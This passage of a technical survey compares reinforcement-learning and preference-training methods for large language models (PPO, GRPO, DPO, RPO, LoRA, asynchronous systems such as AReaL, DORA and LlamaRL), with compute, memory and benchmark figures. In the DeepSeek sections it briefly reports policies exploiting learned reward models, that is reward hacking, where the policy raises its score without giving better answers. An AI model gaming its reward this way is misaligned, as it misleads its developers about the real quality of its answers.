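PPO generates a token ($2N$), runs it through the reference model, the reward model and the critic ($6N$), and trains the policy and the critic on it ($12N$). GRPO has no critic, which saves a forward pass and a training pass, or $8N$. DPO also skips generation and the reward model, which saves another $4N$. These figures exclude prompts, recomputed activations and the extra pass many systems use to recompute the policy's token probabilities.

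Ai2 used the arrangement in the last row to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 (*Tulu 3*, 2024). The reference model processes the stored answers once, before training, and the trainer keeps only the resulting probabilities. This saves memory, and it also saves computation if training makes more than one pass over the data. PPO and GRPO can't compute these probabilities before training because they generate new answers at every step. Ai2 also ran the better and worse answers through the policy separately, which reduced activation memory.

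Real savings can be smaller than the table suggests. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) describes a method that replaces the reward model and the trained critic with one frozen model that predicts scores. By the byte count, it needs 20 bytes per parameter, the same as GRPO and 44 per cent less than PPO's 36. On eight A100s, measured memory per GPU fell by 34 per cent, from 41.4 GB to 27.5 GB, probably because activations and other working memory shrink less than the stored models do.

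Operation counts can be a badly misleading guide to training time. Generation accounts for a tenth of PPO's arithmetic, but it took 85 per cent of each step in NVIDIA's 405-billion-parameter run because its speed depends mainly on reading weights. DPO's advantage in time over PPO can therefore be much larger than the 20-to-8 ratio of their operation counts. When Ai2 compared the two on the same prompts, PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in GPU time.

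Ai2's final runs indicate the scale. In these runs, Ai2 used PPO on tasks whose answers a program can check, so the columns cover different data.

| Tülu 3 model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 10 hours on 8 GPUs (80 GPU-hours) | 65 hours on 8 GPUs (520) |
| 70B | 19 hours on 64 GPUs (1,216) | 60 hours on 48 GPUs (2,880) |
| 405B | not given | 46 hours on 256 GPUs (11,776) |

### Replacing the critic with a group of answers

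PPO needs the critic as a baseline. A score of 0.7 means little until the trainer knows whether the policy usually gets 0.2 or 0.9 on that prompt. GRPO finds out by having the policy answer the same prompt $G$ times. In the version that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model and set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the advantage of answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

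where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage, and the trainer puts it into PPO's clipped objective. The penalty for drifting from the reference model moves from the reward into the loss.

Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) is a close relative. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm than PPO, raises the probability of an answer in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. The leave-one-out version takes the average of the other answers as the baseline:

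$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

RLOO's baseline for each answer leaves out that answer's reward, so it is independent of the answer and doesn't bias the update on average. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that a policy which has already had supervised fine-tuning doesn't need PPO's extra components. In their tests with models of about 7 billion parameters, RLOO beat both PPO and DPO.

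Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. RLOO gives the right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −0.33. GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58 because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the differences when most answers get the same score. If all four answers score the same, both methods give each one an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

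Methods with a critic can use one answer per prompt, but methods that compare answers within a group need at least two, and DeepSeek used 16. At $12N$ of compute per token, 16 answers require $192N$, almost ten times as much as PPO with a single answer. Developers can keep the batch size fixed by using fewer prompts, but each update then has less variety. DeepSeek's batches of 512 answers covered only 32 questions.

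A group average can't show which part of an answer was good, whereas a critic makes a separate prediction at every token. DeepSeek doubts that these predictions are reliable for long reasoning, because the policy may later revise or contradict its earlier steps. It also points out that PPO's penalty adds up over the tokens of an answer, which may discourage long answers.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that activates 2.4 billion parameters per token. In PPO, $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weights in the advantage sum fall off. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual value of 0.95, but came close to it at 1. When $\lambda = 1$ and later rewards are not discounted, the critic's predictions for later tokens cancel out, leaving the reward the answer received minus the critic's prediction at the current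 token. PPO therefore came close to GRPO when its critic was little more than a baseline, which GRPO gets from a group average without training a second model.

### Moving generation out of the training loop

Meta kept a reward model for Llama 3.1 405B but never ran it inside a reinforcement learning loop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of the following steps:

1. Annotators compare two answers to each prompt, usually from two different versions of the model, and sometimes edit the better one.
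2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best available version of the policy writes between 10 and 30 answers per prompt, and the reward model picks one. This is rejection sampling.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model to imitate the chosen answers, together with other data.
5. DPO trains the result, mainly on the newest comparisons.

Generating and scoring 20 answers per prompt takes $80N$ operations for each token of the answer that is kept, and training on that answer takes another $6N$ per token, compared with $20N$ for PPO. But the work is easier to organise. The policy's weights stay fixed for a whole round, so ordinary inference software can generate the answers in large batches on whatever GPUs are free. No trainer has to wait for the longest answer, a crash in one stage doesn't stop the others, and no stage needs more than one trained model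 in memory.

Meta generated the answers with PagedAttention, sharing each prompt's cache among its answers. To avoid running out of memory midway, it set a maximum length and started an answer only when there was enough memory for one that long. Together, these measures more than doubled throughput.

The drawback is that the answers come from an older policy. Ai2 found that DPO worked better when the data included answers from the model it was about to train, and Meta preferred recent comparisons for the same reason. Repeated rounds of DPO can be seen as a very coarse version of the PPO loop, with the generating model changing six times instead of hundreds or thousands.

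Running DPO on a large model also caused problems for Meta, whose model sometimes repeated the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspected the formatting tokens, because they occur in both answers of a pair and the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. It removed these tokens from the loss and added a second loss term that keeps the better answer likely.

NVIDIA had a related problem with Nemotron-4 340B. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), DPO lowered the probability of both answers in each pair while the gap between them grew, and long training improved some benchmarks but worsened others. Both probabilities can fall because the DPO loss depends only on the gap. NVIDIA also added a loss term for imitating the better answer, then trained for one pass over 160,000 pairs in batches of 256, which is 625 steps.

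Three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) followed, on 300,000 pairs. Each round used the previous round's model as its starting point and reference model. DPO uses only the order of two answers and keeps widening the gap between their implied rewards. RPO also uses the reward model's scores, and trains the policy to match the gap between them. If the scores are 4.0 and 3.5, for example, the target gap is 0.5, and RPO doesn't widen it further. The scores can be computed in advance, so the 340-billion-parameter reward model doesn't have to share memory with the policy.

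On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Nemotron-4 scored 61.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 61.7 after DPO and 78.2 after the first round of RPO. RPO also used almost twice as many preference pairs as DPO, with looser quality filtering, so the new loss may not account for the whole gain.

Language models generated over 98 per cent of the data used to align Nemotron-4. NVIDIA began with answers from Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller open model, and used them to align an unfinished version of its own model. That version then generated better data for aligning the next one. NVIDIA did all this while pre-training was still under way, and this overlap would have been harder to arrange with one long PPO run.

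### Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

Ai2 and DeepSeek generated text inside the training loop, but mostly for tasks with a verifiable result. For Tülu 3 405B, Ai2 first ran one pass of length-normalised DPO, which divides the log-probabilities of each answer by its length, with 256 pairs per batch. It then used PPO on mathematics problems. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, so there was no reward model, and Ai2 used a critic of only 8 billion parameters to save compute. In this setup, the models take about 7.4 TB of memory, less than GRPO needs with a full-sized reward model.

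Ai2 used 256 GPUs, with 16 generating text through vLLM and 240 training with ZeRO stage 3. Each step used 1,856 answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Generation took about 550 seconds, sending the new weights to the 16 GPUs took 25 seconds, and training took 1,500 seconds.

Generation in Ai2's run used about 2 per cent of the combined GPU time for generation and training. Ai2's 16 GPUs generated about 3.4 answers per second, while NVIDIA's 672 generated 0.9. Ai2's answers may have been shorter, but that can't explain a gap this large. Ai2 split every layer across 16 GPUs in two nodes and gave that single copy of the model a large batch, while NVIDIA spread each copy over a 21-stage pipeline and gave it 32 answers to generate. Generation therefore accounted for 85 per cent of NVIDIA's run more because of the layout and batch size than because of PPO itself.

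Ai2's run was least efficient during training. Even if every answer had reached 1,024 tokens, each GPU would have performed only about 13 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 76 trillion in NVIDIA's run. ZeRO stage 3 is inefficient when each GPU has little text to process, and Ai2's GPUs each had only about eight answers per step.

Hardware failures and communication timeouts between GPUs also forced Ai2 to restart the run fairly often. Ai2 could test few settings at this size. It had planned for 300,000 answers but ran out of compute after 75 steps, or about 139,000 answers. The MATH benchmark score rose by more than 5 points within the first 25 steps and was still climbing when the run stopped.

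DeepSeek-R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero start from DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A critic of that size would add 10.7 TB of memory. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, more than 5 million answers in all. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. DeepSeek used rules to check the results of mathematics, coding and logic problems. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because policies exploited them in long runs, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the process.

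The policy generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 updates, so the GPUs had a far larger batch to work on during generation than a single update would provide. After each stage, DeepSeek moved that stage's models to CPU memory or disk to make room for the next. The checking programs ran alongside generation and scoring, so they added little time. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy, because a good policy may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

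DeepSeek used preference rewards only near the end of R1's training, adding rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage. It had trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs judged by DeepSeek V3, and the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek kept this part short because more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without giving better answers.

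| Model | How it learned preferences | Reason stated for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | DPO, then three rounds of RPO | RPO reduces DPO's overfitting; no reason given for leaving out PPO |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Six rounds of rejection sampling, fine-tuning and DPO | DPO needed less compute than PPO and performed better |
| Tülu 3 405B | Length-normalised DPO | DPO scored about as well as PPO and was more economical |
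| DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO with reward models, for 400 steps | A critic costs memory and compute, and predicts long answers badly |

NVIDIA has not said why it did not use PPO for Nemotron-4 340B, but slow generation may have been the reason. In May 2024 it published the code that made generation in NeMo-Aligner fast, and it released the model in June. Most of the alignment work must have taken place before the code came out, when generation was still much slower.

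### Comparisons of DPO and PPO

DPO already had a good record before the 405-billion-parameter models. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), Ai2's paper on Tülu 2, reported that DPO worked "without issues" at 70 billion parameters and clearly improved open-ended answers, though it made them longer and hurt performance in languages other than English. The 70-billion-parameter model was the largest public DPO-trained model Ai2 knew of at the time.

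Researchers who compared the two methods directly often favoured PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) gives a small example of how DPO can go wrong. There are three possible answers, and the data contain only one comparison, in which the first is preferred to the second. The reference model never gives the third. DPO can reach its minimum loss with a policy that gives the first answer 10 per cent of the time and the third 90 per cent, because the loss only requires the second to become far less likely than the first. The rest of the probability can go to an answer nobody has judged. PPO avoids this because its penalty rules out answers that the reference model never gives. NVIDIA's observation that both answers in a pair became less likely is consistent with this example, since the lost probability must have gone to other answers.

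In experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. To achieve this, PPO needed adjustments including large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the policy.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained 13-billion-parameter models and found a smaller gap. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, improving some scores by up to 8 points. A larger reward model helped in mathematics but made little difference elsewhere.

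Some of the same researchers then worked on Tülu 3, where the result leaned the other way. In an early test on one public dataset, the starting model had an average score of 55.7 across benchmarks:

| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |
| SimPO (needs no reference model) | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |

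Across six settings, length-normalised DPO ranged from almost 8 points below PPO to 1.8 points above it, so the ranking could easily have depended on how long a team searched for good settings. In a later comparison on identical prompts, PPO scored slightly below DPO. Ai2 had trained its reward model only once, without tuning, and says that PPO could well improve with more compute or tuning.

Meta's claim that DPO performed better than PPO is most relevant to models of this size, since it concerns large-scale training. But Meta published no scores, model sizes or settings for its PPO trials, so it is hard to know how much effort Meta put into them.

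### Training only a small part of the weights

LoRA can reduce the memory needed by any of these methods. At 405 billion parameters, the frozen weights take 0.81 TB, and the small trained matrices add very little. Switching those matrices off restores the starting model, which can serve as the reference, so a separate copy isn't needed. Not counting activations, DPO could then fit on eleven 80 GB GPUs, compared with 92 for full training.

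LoRA also cuts the arithmetic of training from about $6N$ to $4N$ per token, because the GPUs skip the gradients of the frozen weights. Generation takes as long as before. In NVIDIA's 405-billion-parameter PPO run, training took only 3 per cent of each step, so LoRA would have saved a lot of memory but almost no time.

Shen and colleagues tested LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They used SteerLM, a supervised method that trains a model on answers labelled with scores for qualities such as helpfulness, so that users can later ask for high scores. They trained 89 million LoRA parameters, all in the attention layers.

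| | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest 80 GB GPUs | 32 | 8 |
| Speed per GPU | 1× | 5× |
| MT-Bench score | 7.54 | 7.43 |

Shen and colleagues regard the difference of 0.11 in the score as noise. Less arithmetic alone would make training only 1.5 times as fast, so most of the speed-up probably came from using fewer GPUs per copy of the model, which reduced communication and left more room for large micro-batches. SteerLM generates no text while it trains, so the fivefold gain wouldn't carry over to PPO.

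The most encouraging evidence for using LoRA in reinforcement learning comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines. On mathematics problems, LoRA matched full training even at rank 1, the smallest possible size of the added matrices. Their explanation is that marking an answer right or wrong gives roughly one bit of information, so even hundreds of thousands of answers contain less information than a few million trained parameters can store. Supervised training provides information with every token, and in the supervised experiments LoRA fell behind full training once the dataset was too large for its capacity.

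The study is a limited guide to preference training on the largest models, because its reinforcement learning runs used models of about 8 billion parameters and answers that a program could check. A learned reward model gives finer scores than right or wrong, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times that of full training, and it worked less well when applied only to the attention layers, which is how Shen and colleagues had applied it.

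### Whether cost or quality decided

Three of the four developers cited resource use when explaining their choice. Ai2 chose DPO for preference tuning largely because PPO took more resources to run and refine. DeepSeek dropped the critic partly to save memory and compute, and Meta listed lower compute first among DPO's advantages.

PPO was feasible at this scale, however. NVIDIA used 6,144 GPUs to pre-train Nemotron-4 340B. PPO with four models of that size needs 12.3 TB of memory, which fits on 154 GPUs, or 2.5 per cent of that cluster. Ai2 had far less hardware but ran PPO on a 405-billion-parameter model with a small critic.

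The other explanation is that DPO gave better models. Meta says so, and Ai2's scores point slightly in the same direction, though Xu and Ivison found the opposite with smaller models. These results are hard to separate from cost. A team that can run DPO ten times for every PPO run will find better settings for DPO and then see it perform better. DeepSeek's experiment shows how much settings can matter, since one change to $\lambda$ removed most of PPO's disadvantage. Cost probably influenced the choice of DPO in 2024, mainly by limiting how many experiments developers could run.

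That explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 less well. DeepSeek was willing to generate millions of very long answers when rules could check them, and it already had the software and reward models to train on preferences for longer. It stopped preference training after 400 steps because the reward model was no longer reliable, and a faster system would not have changed that.

The comparisons by Xu, Ivison, Ai2 and DeepSeek that report both model sizes and results cover models of up to 34 billion parameters. A fair test of PPO against DPO at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would need to use the same preference data for both, tune them equally thoroughly, and count the compute used for tuning as well as for the final run.

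## 2025–2026: Generating and training at the same time

### Waiting for the longest answer

A synchronous step can't end before its longest answer does. Suppose the GPUs generate 16 answers side by side at a steady rate, 15 of them 4,000 tokens long and one 32,000. After the first 4,000 tokens, only one answer is still running, and it takes up the remaining seven-eighths of the generation time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, measure the idle share as

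$$\frac{L_{\max}-\bar{L}}{L_{\max}}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest answer and $\bar{L}$ the average length. The average here is 5,750 tokens, so the idle share is 82 per cent. With more short answers in the batch, it approaches 87.5 per cent.

In Meituan's training logs, this share grew from 74 per cent at step 20 to 88.5 per cent at step 100, when the longest answer had 30,720 tokens and the average was 3,536. The formula assumes that all answers start together, so it overstates GPU idle time for large batches, where some prompts wait for memory and start when short answers finish.

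Long generation times were less of a problem for chat-style RLHF because its answers were short. Answers averaged 916 tokens in NVIDIA's 405-billion-parameter PPO run, whereas DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536. At 30 milliseconds per token, the minimum for that PPO run's layout, 1,000 tokens take half a minute and 32,000 take 16 minutes. Adding GPUs helps little because each GPU then has fewer answers to generate at once (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *AReaL*).

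Discarding the unfinished answers would favour short answers and distort the group averages that GRPO relies on. Hu and colleagues at Meituan also argue that the policy learns most from the longest answers, but their evidence only partly supports this. Under GRPO, the policy learns most from problems it solves about half the time, because the rewards within a group then differ most. Those problems had fairly long answers, but the longest came from the hardest problems, where the reward variance was less than half as large.

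### Separate generators and trainers

A simple remedy is to generate the next batch while training on the last one, as NVIDIA did with DeepSeek V3. But each batch still has to wait for its longest answer. Fully asynchronous systems such as AReaL, from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, remove that wait as well:

1. Generators on their own GPUs write answers continuously. When one answer ends, they start on another prompt.
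2. Each answer carries the version number of the weights that wrote it.
3. A separate service scores finished answers and puts them in a buffer.
4. The trainer takes a batch as soon as the buffer holds enough answers, oldest first, and uses each answer once.
5. After the update, the version number rises by one and the generators load the new weights.

If version 7 wrote an answer and the trainer uses it to update version 10, its staleness is three. AReaL limits staleness by holding back new prompts. Let $i$ be the current version, $B$ the batch size, $K$ the maximum staleness, and $N$ the number of answers requested since the start of the run, including the next one. The controller requests that answer only if

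$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + K$$

With batches of 512, $K = 4$ and version 10, the limit is 7,680 answers. The trainer has already used 5,120 of them, so at most 2,560, or five batches, can be in progress or waiting in the buffer. With $K = 0$ there is room for only one batch, and the system becomes synchronous. The rule limits only the total number of answers, so a single very long answer could still fall further behind, and so AReaL also filters the data for staleness.

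Dividing the GPUs between generation and training doesn't save time by itself. Suppose generation takes 60 seconds and training takes 40 when each uses all 100 GPUs. If 60 GPUs generate and 40 train, and speed is proportional to the number of GPUs, both tasks take 100 seconds, the same as taking turns. The gain comes from not waiting for long answers, giving each generator a larger batch, and choosing a layout that suits each task. The split also has to match the workload. Fu and colleagues gave three-quarters of their GPUs to generation because early tests showed higher throughput than with an even split.

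Results from *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026), an RL engine from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, give a rough idea of how much stale answers contribute to the speedup. A single setting in Relax controls the allowed staleness. On a cluster of H800s (a version of the H100 with slower links), its mode without stale answers trained a 4-billion-parameter model 1.12 times as fast as colocated training, and its fully asynchronous mode 1.76 times as fast. Allowing stale answers therefore accounted for a factor of about 1.6. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the asynchronous mode was twice as fast as colocated training. Zhang and colleagues report that all modes reached the same reward level.

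### What happens to unfinished answers

When new weights arrive, the generators are in the middle of many answers. The system can handle these in three ways:

| Policy | Example | Versions behind one answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the answer under the old weights | DORA | One | The generators must hold several versions of the model at once |
| Interrupt, rebuild the KV cache and resume | AReaL | Often several | The generators reprocess all the text so far after each update |
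| Swap the weights and keep the old cache | PipelineRL | Often several | New weights read a cache that old weights produced |

DORA runs each version on its own group of GPUs. As the old answers finish, the GPUs for old versions run out of work, while those with the newest version have too much. A central program keeps reassigning GPUs in proportion to the remaining work. It can move an unfinished answer and its KV cache to another copy of the same version, since identical weights produce the same cache. Reusing the cache cut the average generation time of a 32-billion-parameter model from 183 seconds to 166. DORA's sliding window of versions advances only when the trainer has received every answer from the oldest version, so no answer can exceed the staleness limit.

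AReaL discards the caches at every update and recomputes them with the new weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s, reprocessing a 20,000-token answer takes about a second at peak speed. The memory left after loading the weights holds about 40 such answers, so recomputing their caches would add about 40 seconds after every update. Even so, in AReaL's tests with small models, interrupting generation instead of waiting raised generation throughput by 12 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

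PipelineRL, a system from ServiceNow, avoids this recomputation by loading the new weights between two tokens and continuing with the existing cache. The token probabilities then differ slightly from those the trainer would compute for the same text with either the old or the new weights.

Updating the weights partway through an answer also raises a theoretical question, because PPO assumes that one old policy generated the whole answer. Fu and colleagues prove that an interrupted answer is equivalent to one drawn from a single policy that follows whichever version was in use at each position. Hu and colleagues at Meituan object that the advantage of an early token then depends on the later versions that finish the answer, so estimating it as if one version had generated everything introduces a bias. They call their analysis stylised, and it leaves out the corrections that real systems apply.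 They also acknowledge that interruption has a benefit, since the later part of each answer comes from newer weights.

### Correcting for stale answers

The trainer needs to know how the current policy would perform, but the buffer contains answers from earlier versions. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each answer the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

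where $\mu$ is the version that wrote the answer, $T$ its length in tokens and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. An answer that the current policy is twice as likely to give counts double, which makes up for its appearing half as often in the data. With exact ratios, the weighted gradient is correct on average, no matter how old the answers are.

The problem is the weight's variance, because the weight has one factor per token and small differences multiply. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, a difference of about 1 per cent. If those logarithms are normally distributed and the weights average 1, the variance of the weight is $e^{0.0001T}-1$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. That is 0.1 for 1,000 tokens but 23.5 for 32,000. With a variance of 23.5, 512 weighted answers give about as much information as 21 fresh ones. If the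 policy moves further and the standard deviation doubles, the variance for 32,000 tokens exceeds 300,000, and one or two answers can dominate the batch.

The usual fix is to cap the weights so that no answer dominates. But capping gives too little weight to answers that the policy has moved towards, which biases the gradient. Lowering the cap reduces variance but increases this bias. PPO and GRPO avoid the long product by using a separate ratio for each token. This also adds some bias, because it ignores how the probability of the preceding text has changed.

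PPO's clipping causes another problem with stale answers, because it keeps the policy close to the version that wrote the answer, which may by now be a worse model. Suppose the old version gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the policy has since raised it to 0.15. The ratio is 1.5, above the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, so if the token has a positive advantage, it is already clipped when the new update begins and adds nothing to the gradient.

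Fu and colleagues use a decoupled objective, an idea from research on game-playing agents, which separates the two roles of the old policy:

$$J(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(u_t\hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(u_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right],\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}$$

All probabilities are for the token at position $t$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ is the policy just before the training step. In the example, $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}/\mu$ is 1.5, so the token is weighted by 1.5. The ratio $u_t$ starts at 1, and clipping limits only the change made in this step. Computing $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ takes an extra forward pass over each batch.

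Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaRL*, a paper from Meta, instead drop PPO's clipping and multiply each token's gradient by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu},\,c\right)$$

with a cap $c$ between 2 and 10. CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, is a correction of the same kind. He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, describe it as a token-level version of capping the weights. When a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.30 and its advantage is positive, PPO ignores the token, while a cap of 2 keeps it with a weight of 2. In Meta's early tests, its one-sided cap worked as well as PPO's clipping or slightly better. The ratio also absorbs differences between the generation and training software, including any that come from generating with 8-bit weights.

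### LlamaRL at 405 billion parameters

Meta tested LlamaRL on Llama 3.1 405B with 1,024 H100s. In the asynchronous runs, half the GPUs generated answers and the other half trained the model. Each step used 2,048 answers, four for each of 512 maths prompts.

| Mode | GPUs per training copy | GPUs per generating copy | Answers generated at once | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 64 | 64 | 512 | 635.8 |
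| Asynchronous | 32 | 32 | 512 | 240.8 |
| Asynchronous | 16 | 16 | 1,536 | 100.5 |
| Asynchronous, 8-bit generation | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 59.5 |

The run in the last row is 10.7 times as fast as the one in the first. Changes in layout and precision, the only differences between the three asynchronous runs, account for a factor of four. Switching to asynchronous training accounts for at most a factor of 2.6, and that step also halved the number of GPUs per copy. With 8-bit weights, a copy of the model fits into a single eight-GPU node, which was impossible in NVIDIA's 16-bit PPO run. The 64 generating copies then have room for all 2,048 answers at once.

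Meta compares its baseline to DeepSpeed-Chat, but the baseline uses the same layout for generation and training, which DeepSpeed-Chat's hybrid engine was built to avoid. A synchronous system that reshards the model, as HybridFlow does, would probably have narrowed the gap.

The same limitation applies to Meta's proof that LlamaRL can always run faster than a synchronous system on the same hardware. The proof assumes that a synchronous system uses one layout throughout and keeps the training state and the generating copy in memory together. Without those assumptions, and if switching layouts takes no time, both systems take the same time in Meta's equations. The equations also leave out the time spent waiting for long answers, which is the stronger argument for asynchronous training.

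LlamaRL was still much faster in absolute terms than NVIDIA's PPO run, processing 34 answers per second compared with 0.8 on almost as many GPUs. But NVIDIA's run also had a 405-billion-parameter critic and reward model, while LlamaRL's used a program to check the answers, and its answers may have been shorter. On 256 GPUs, LlamaRL was 2.5 times as fast as Meta's baseline for an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.0 times as fast for a 70-billion-parameter one.

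Meta compared the quality of asynchronous and synchronous training only at 8 billion parameters. The asynchronous run matched the synchronous one on two maths benchmarks and did slightly better on a third. Meta left out the 70-billion-parameter model because training on the dataset used for this comparison alone hardly improved it. With more varied data, asynchronous training at 8 and 70 billion parameters was sometimes unstable until Meta added the importance correction.

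### AReaL, DORA and Laminar

AReaL's tests are smaller but measure both speed and model quality. Fu and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths or programming, using 128 to 384 H800s. They compared AReaL with its own synchronous mode and with verl, the released version of HybridFlow. Scores are percentages on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) for the first two models and on LiveCodeBench (programming) for the other two.

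| Model | verl, hours | AReaL synchronous, hours | AReaL asynchronous, hours | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7B | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 14B | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32B | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

Fu and colleagues measured their largest reported speed-up, 2.77 times, against AReaL's own synchronous mode. AReaL was 2.3 times as fast as verl on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.5 times as fast on one with 32 billion. The scores are almost identical, but each comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

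Meituan tested DORA with a 32-billion-parameter model. DORA's throughput was 1.65 times that of synchronous training on 64 H800s and 2.12 times on 128. It was also 17 and 11 per cent faster, respectively, than a partial-rollout system, which interrupts long answers and resumes them later. Most of the gain therefore came from not waiting for long answers, and a smaller part from letting each answer finish under its original weights. Meituan wrote all the baselines in its own framework and did not compare DORA with AReaL or verl.

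The largest DORA runs trained a mixture-of-experts model of about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 accelerators. Generation was 3.6 times as fast as in Meituan's synchronous system on mathematics and tool use, and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks, where the model acts over many turns and answer lengths vary most. Whole training steps were two to four times as fast. Meituan says quality did not suffer, but its published comparison of learning curves covers a run of only 100 steps on 72 GPUs. In that run, both $K=1$ and $K=3$ stayed close to synchronous training, though the policy learned somewhat more slowly with $K=3$.

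*Laminar* (2025), by several of HybridFlow's developers, also lets different versions of the policy generate at the same time. According to Hu and colleagues at Meituan, Laminar distributes weights through two tiers of relays in CPU memory, whereas DORA's GPUs send weights directly to one another.

### The case for synchronous training

Almost all the large asynchronous runs used tasks whose answers a program can check. For preference training, the direct evidence is older and comes from smaller models. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the approach with learned rewards, using models of 2.8 and 8 billion parameters on a single machine, according to *LlamaRL*. Fu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that stale answers can also slow or harm learning in RLHF.

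Synchronous training is easier to set up and debug. A single version of the model generates each batch, the ordinary PPO or GRPO objective applies, and there is no $K$ or cap to choose. If performance drops, staleness between batches can't be the cause. In Meta's asynchronous runs, performance sometimes dropped suddenly and sometimes gradually. This instability depended on how staleness interacted with the architecture, the data and other optimisations, so finding such a fault may take many expensive runs.

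Resharding, or overlapping generation and scoring as RLHFuse does, provides some of the speedup without stale batches. Asynchronous training also helps less when answers are short, as they usually are in preference training. Fu and colleagues saw smaller gains at shorter lengths because generation couldn't keep up with training.

But synchronous training usually involves some staleness too. R1-Zero's training made 16 updates per round of generation, so the last update used answers that were 15 updates old. In practice, developers choose how much staleness to accept, and synchronous training keeps it low and predictable.

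### How much staleness is tolerable

Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with different values of $K$. The table gives the AIME 2024 scores, in per cent, with ordinary PPO and with the decoupled objective. With fully synchronous training, the model scored 42.0.

| Maximum staleness $K$ | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
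| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| Unlimited | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the decoupled objective, the score hardly changes up to $K=8$. Ordinary PPO scores lowest at $K=4$, well below its score with no limit on staleness. More staleness is unlikely to help, so the low score at $K=4$ is probably due to chance in a single run, and differences of a point or two elsewhere in the table may be too.

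Meituan offers another argument that $K=3$ is harmless. Answers that were one version old were correct 55.6 per cent of the time, against 58.9 per cent for fresh ones, but the gap almost vanished when Hu and colleagues compared problems of equal difficulty. They defined difficulty by the share of correct answers, though, so fresh and stale answers to problems in the same group will have similar pass rates almost by definition. The comparison also doesn't test what the policy learns from the answers. The learning curves for $K=1$ and $K=3$ are better evidence.

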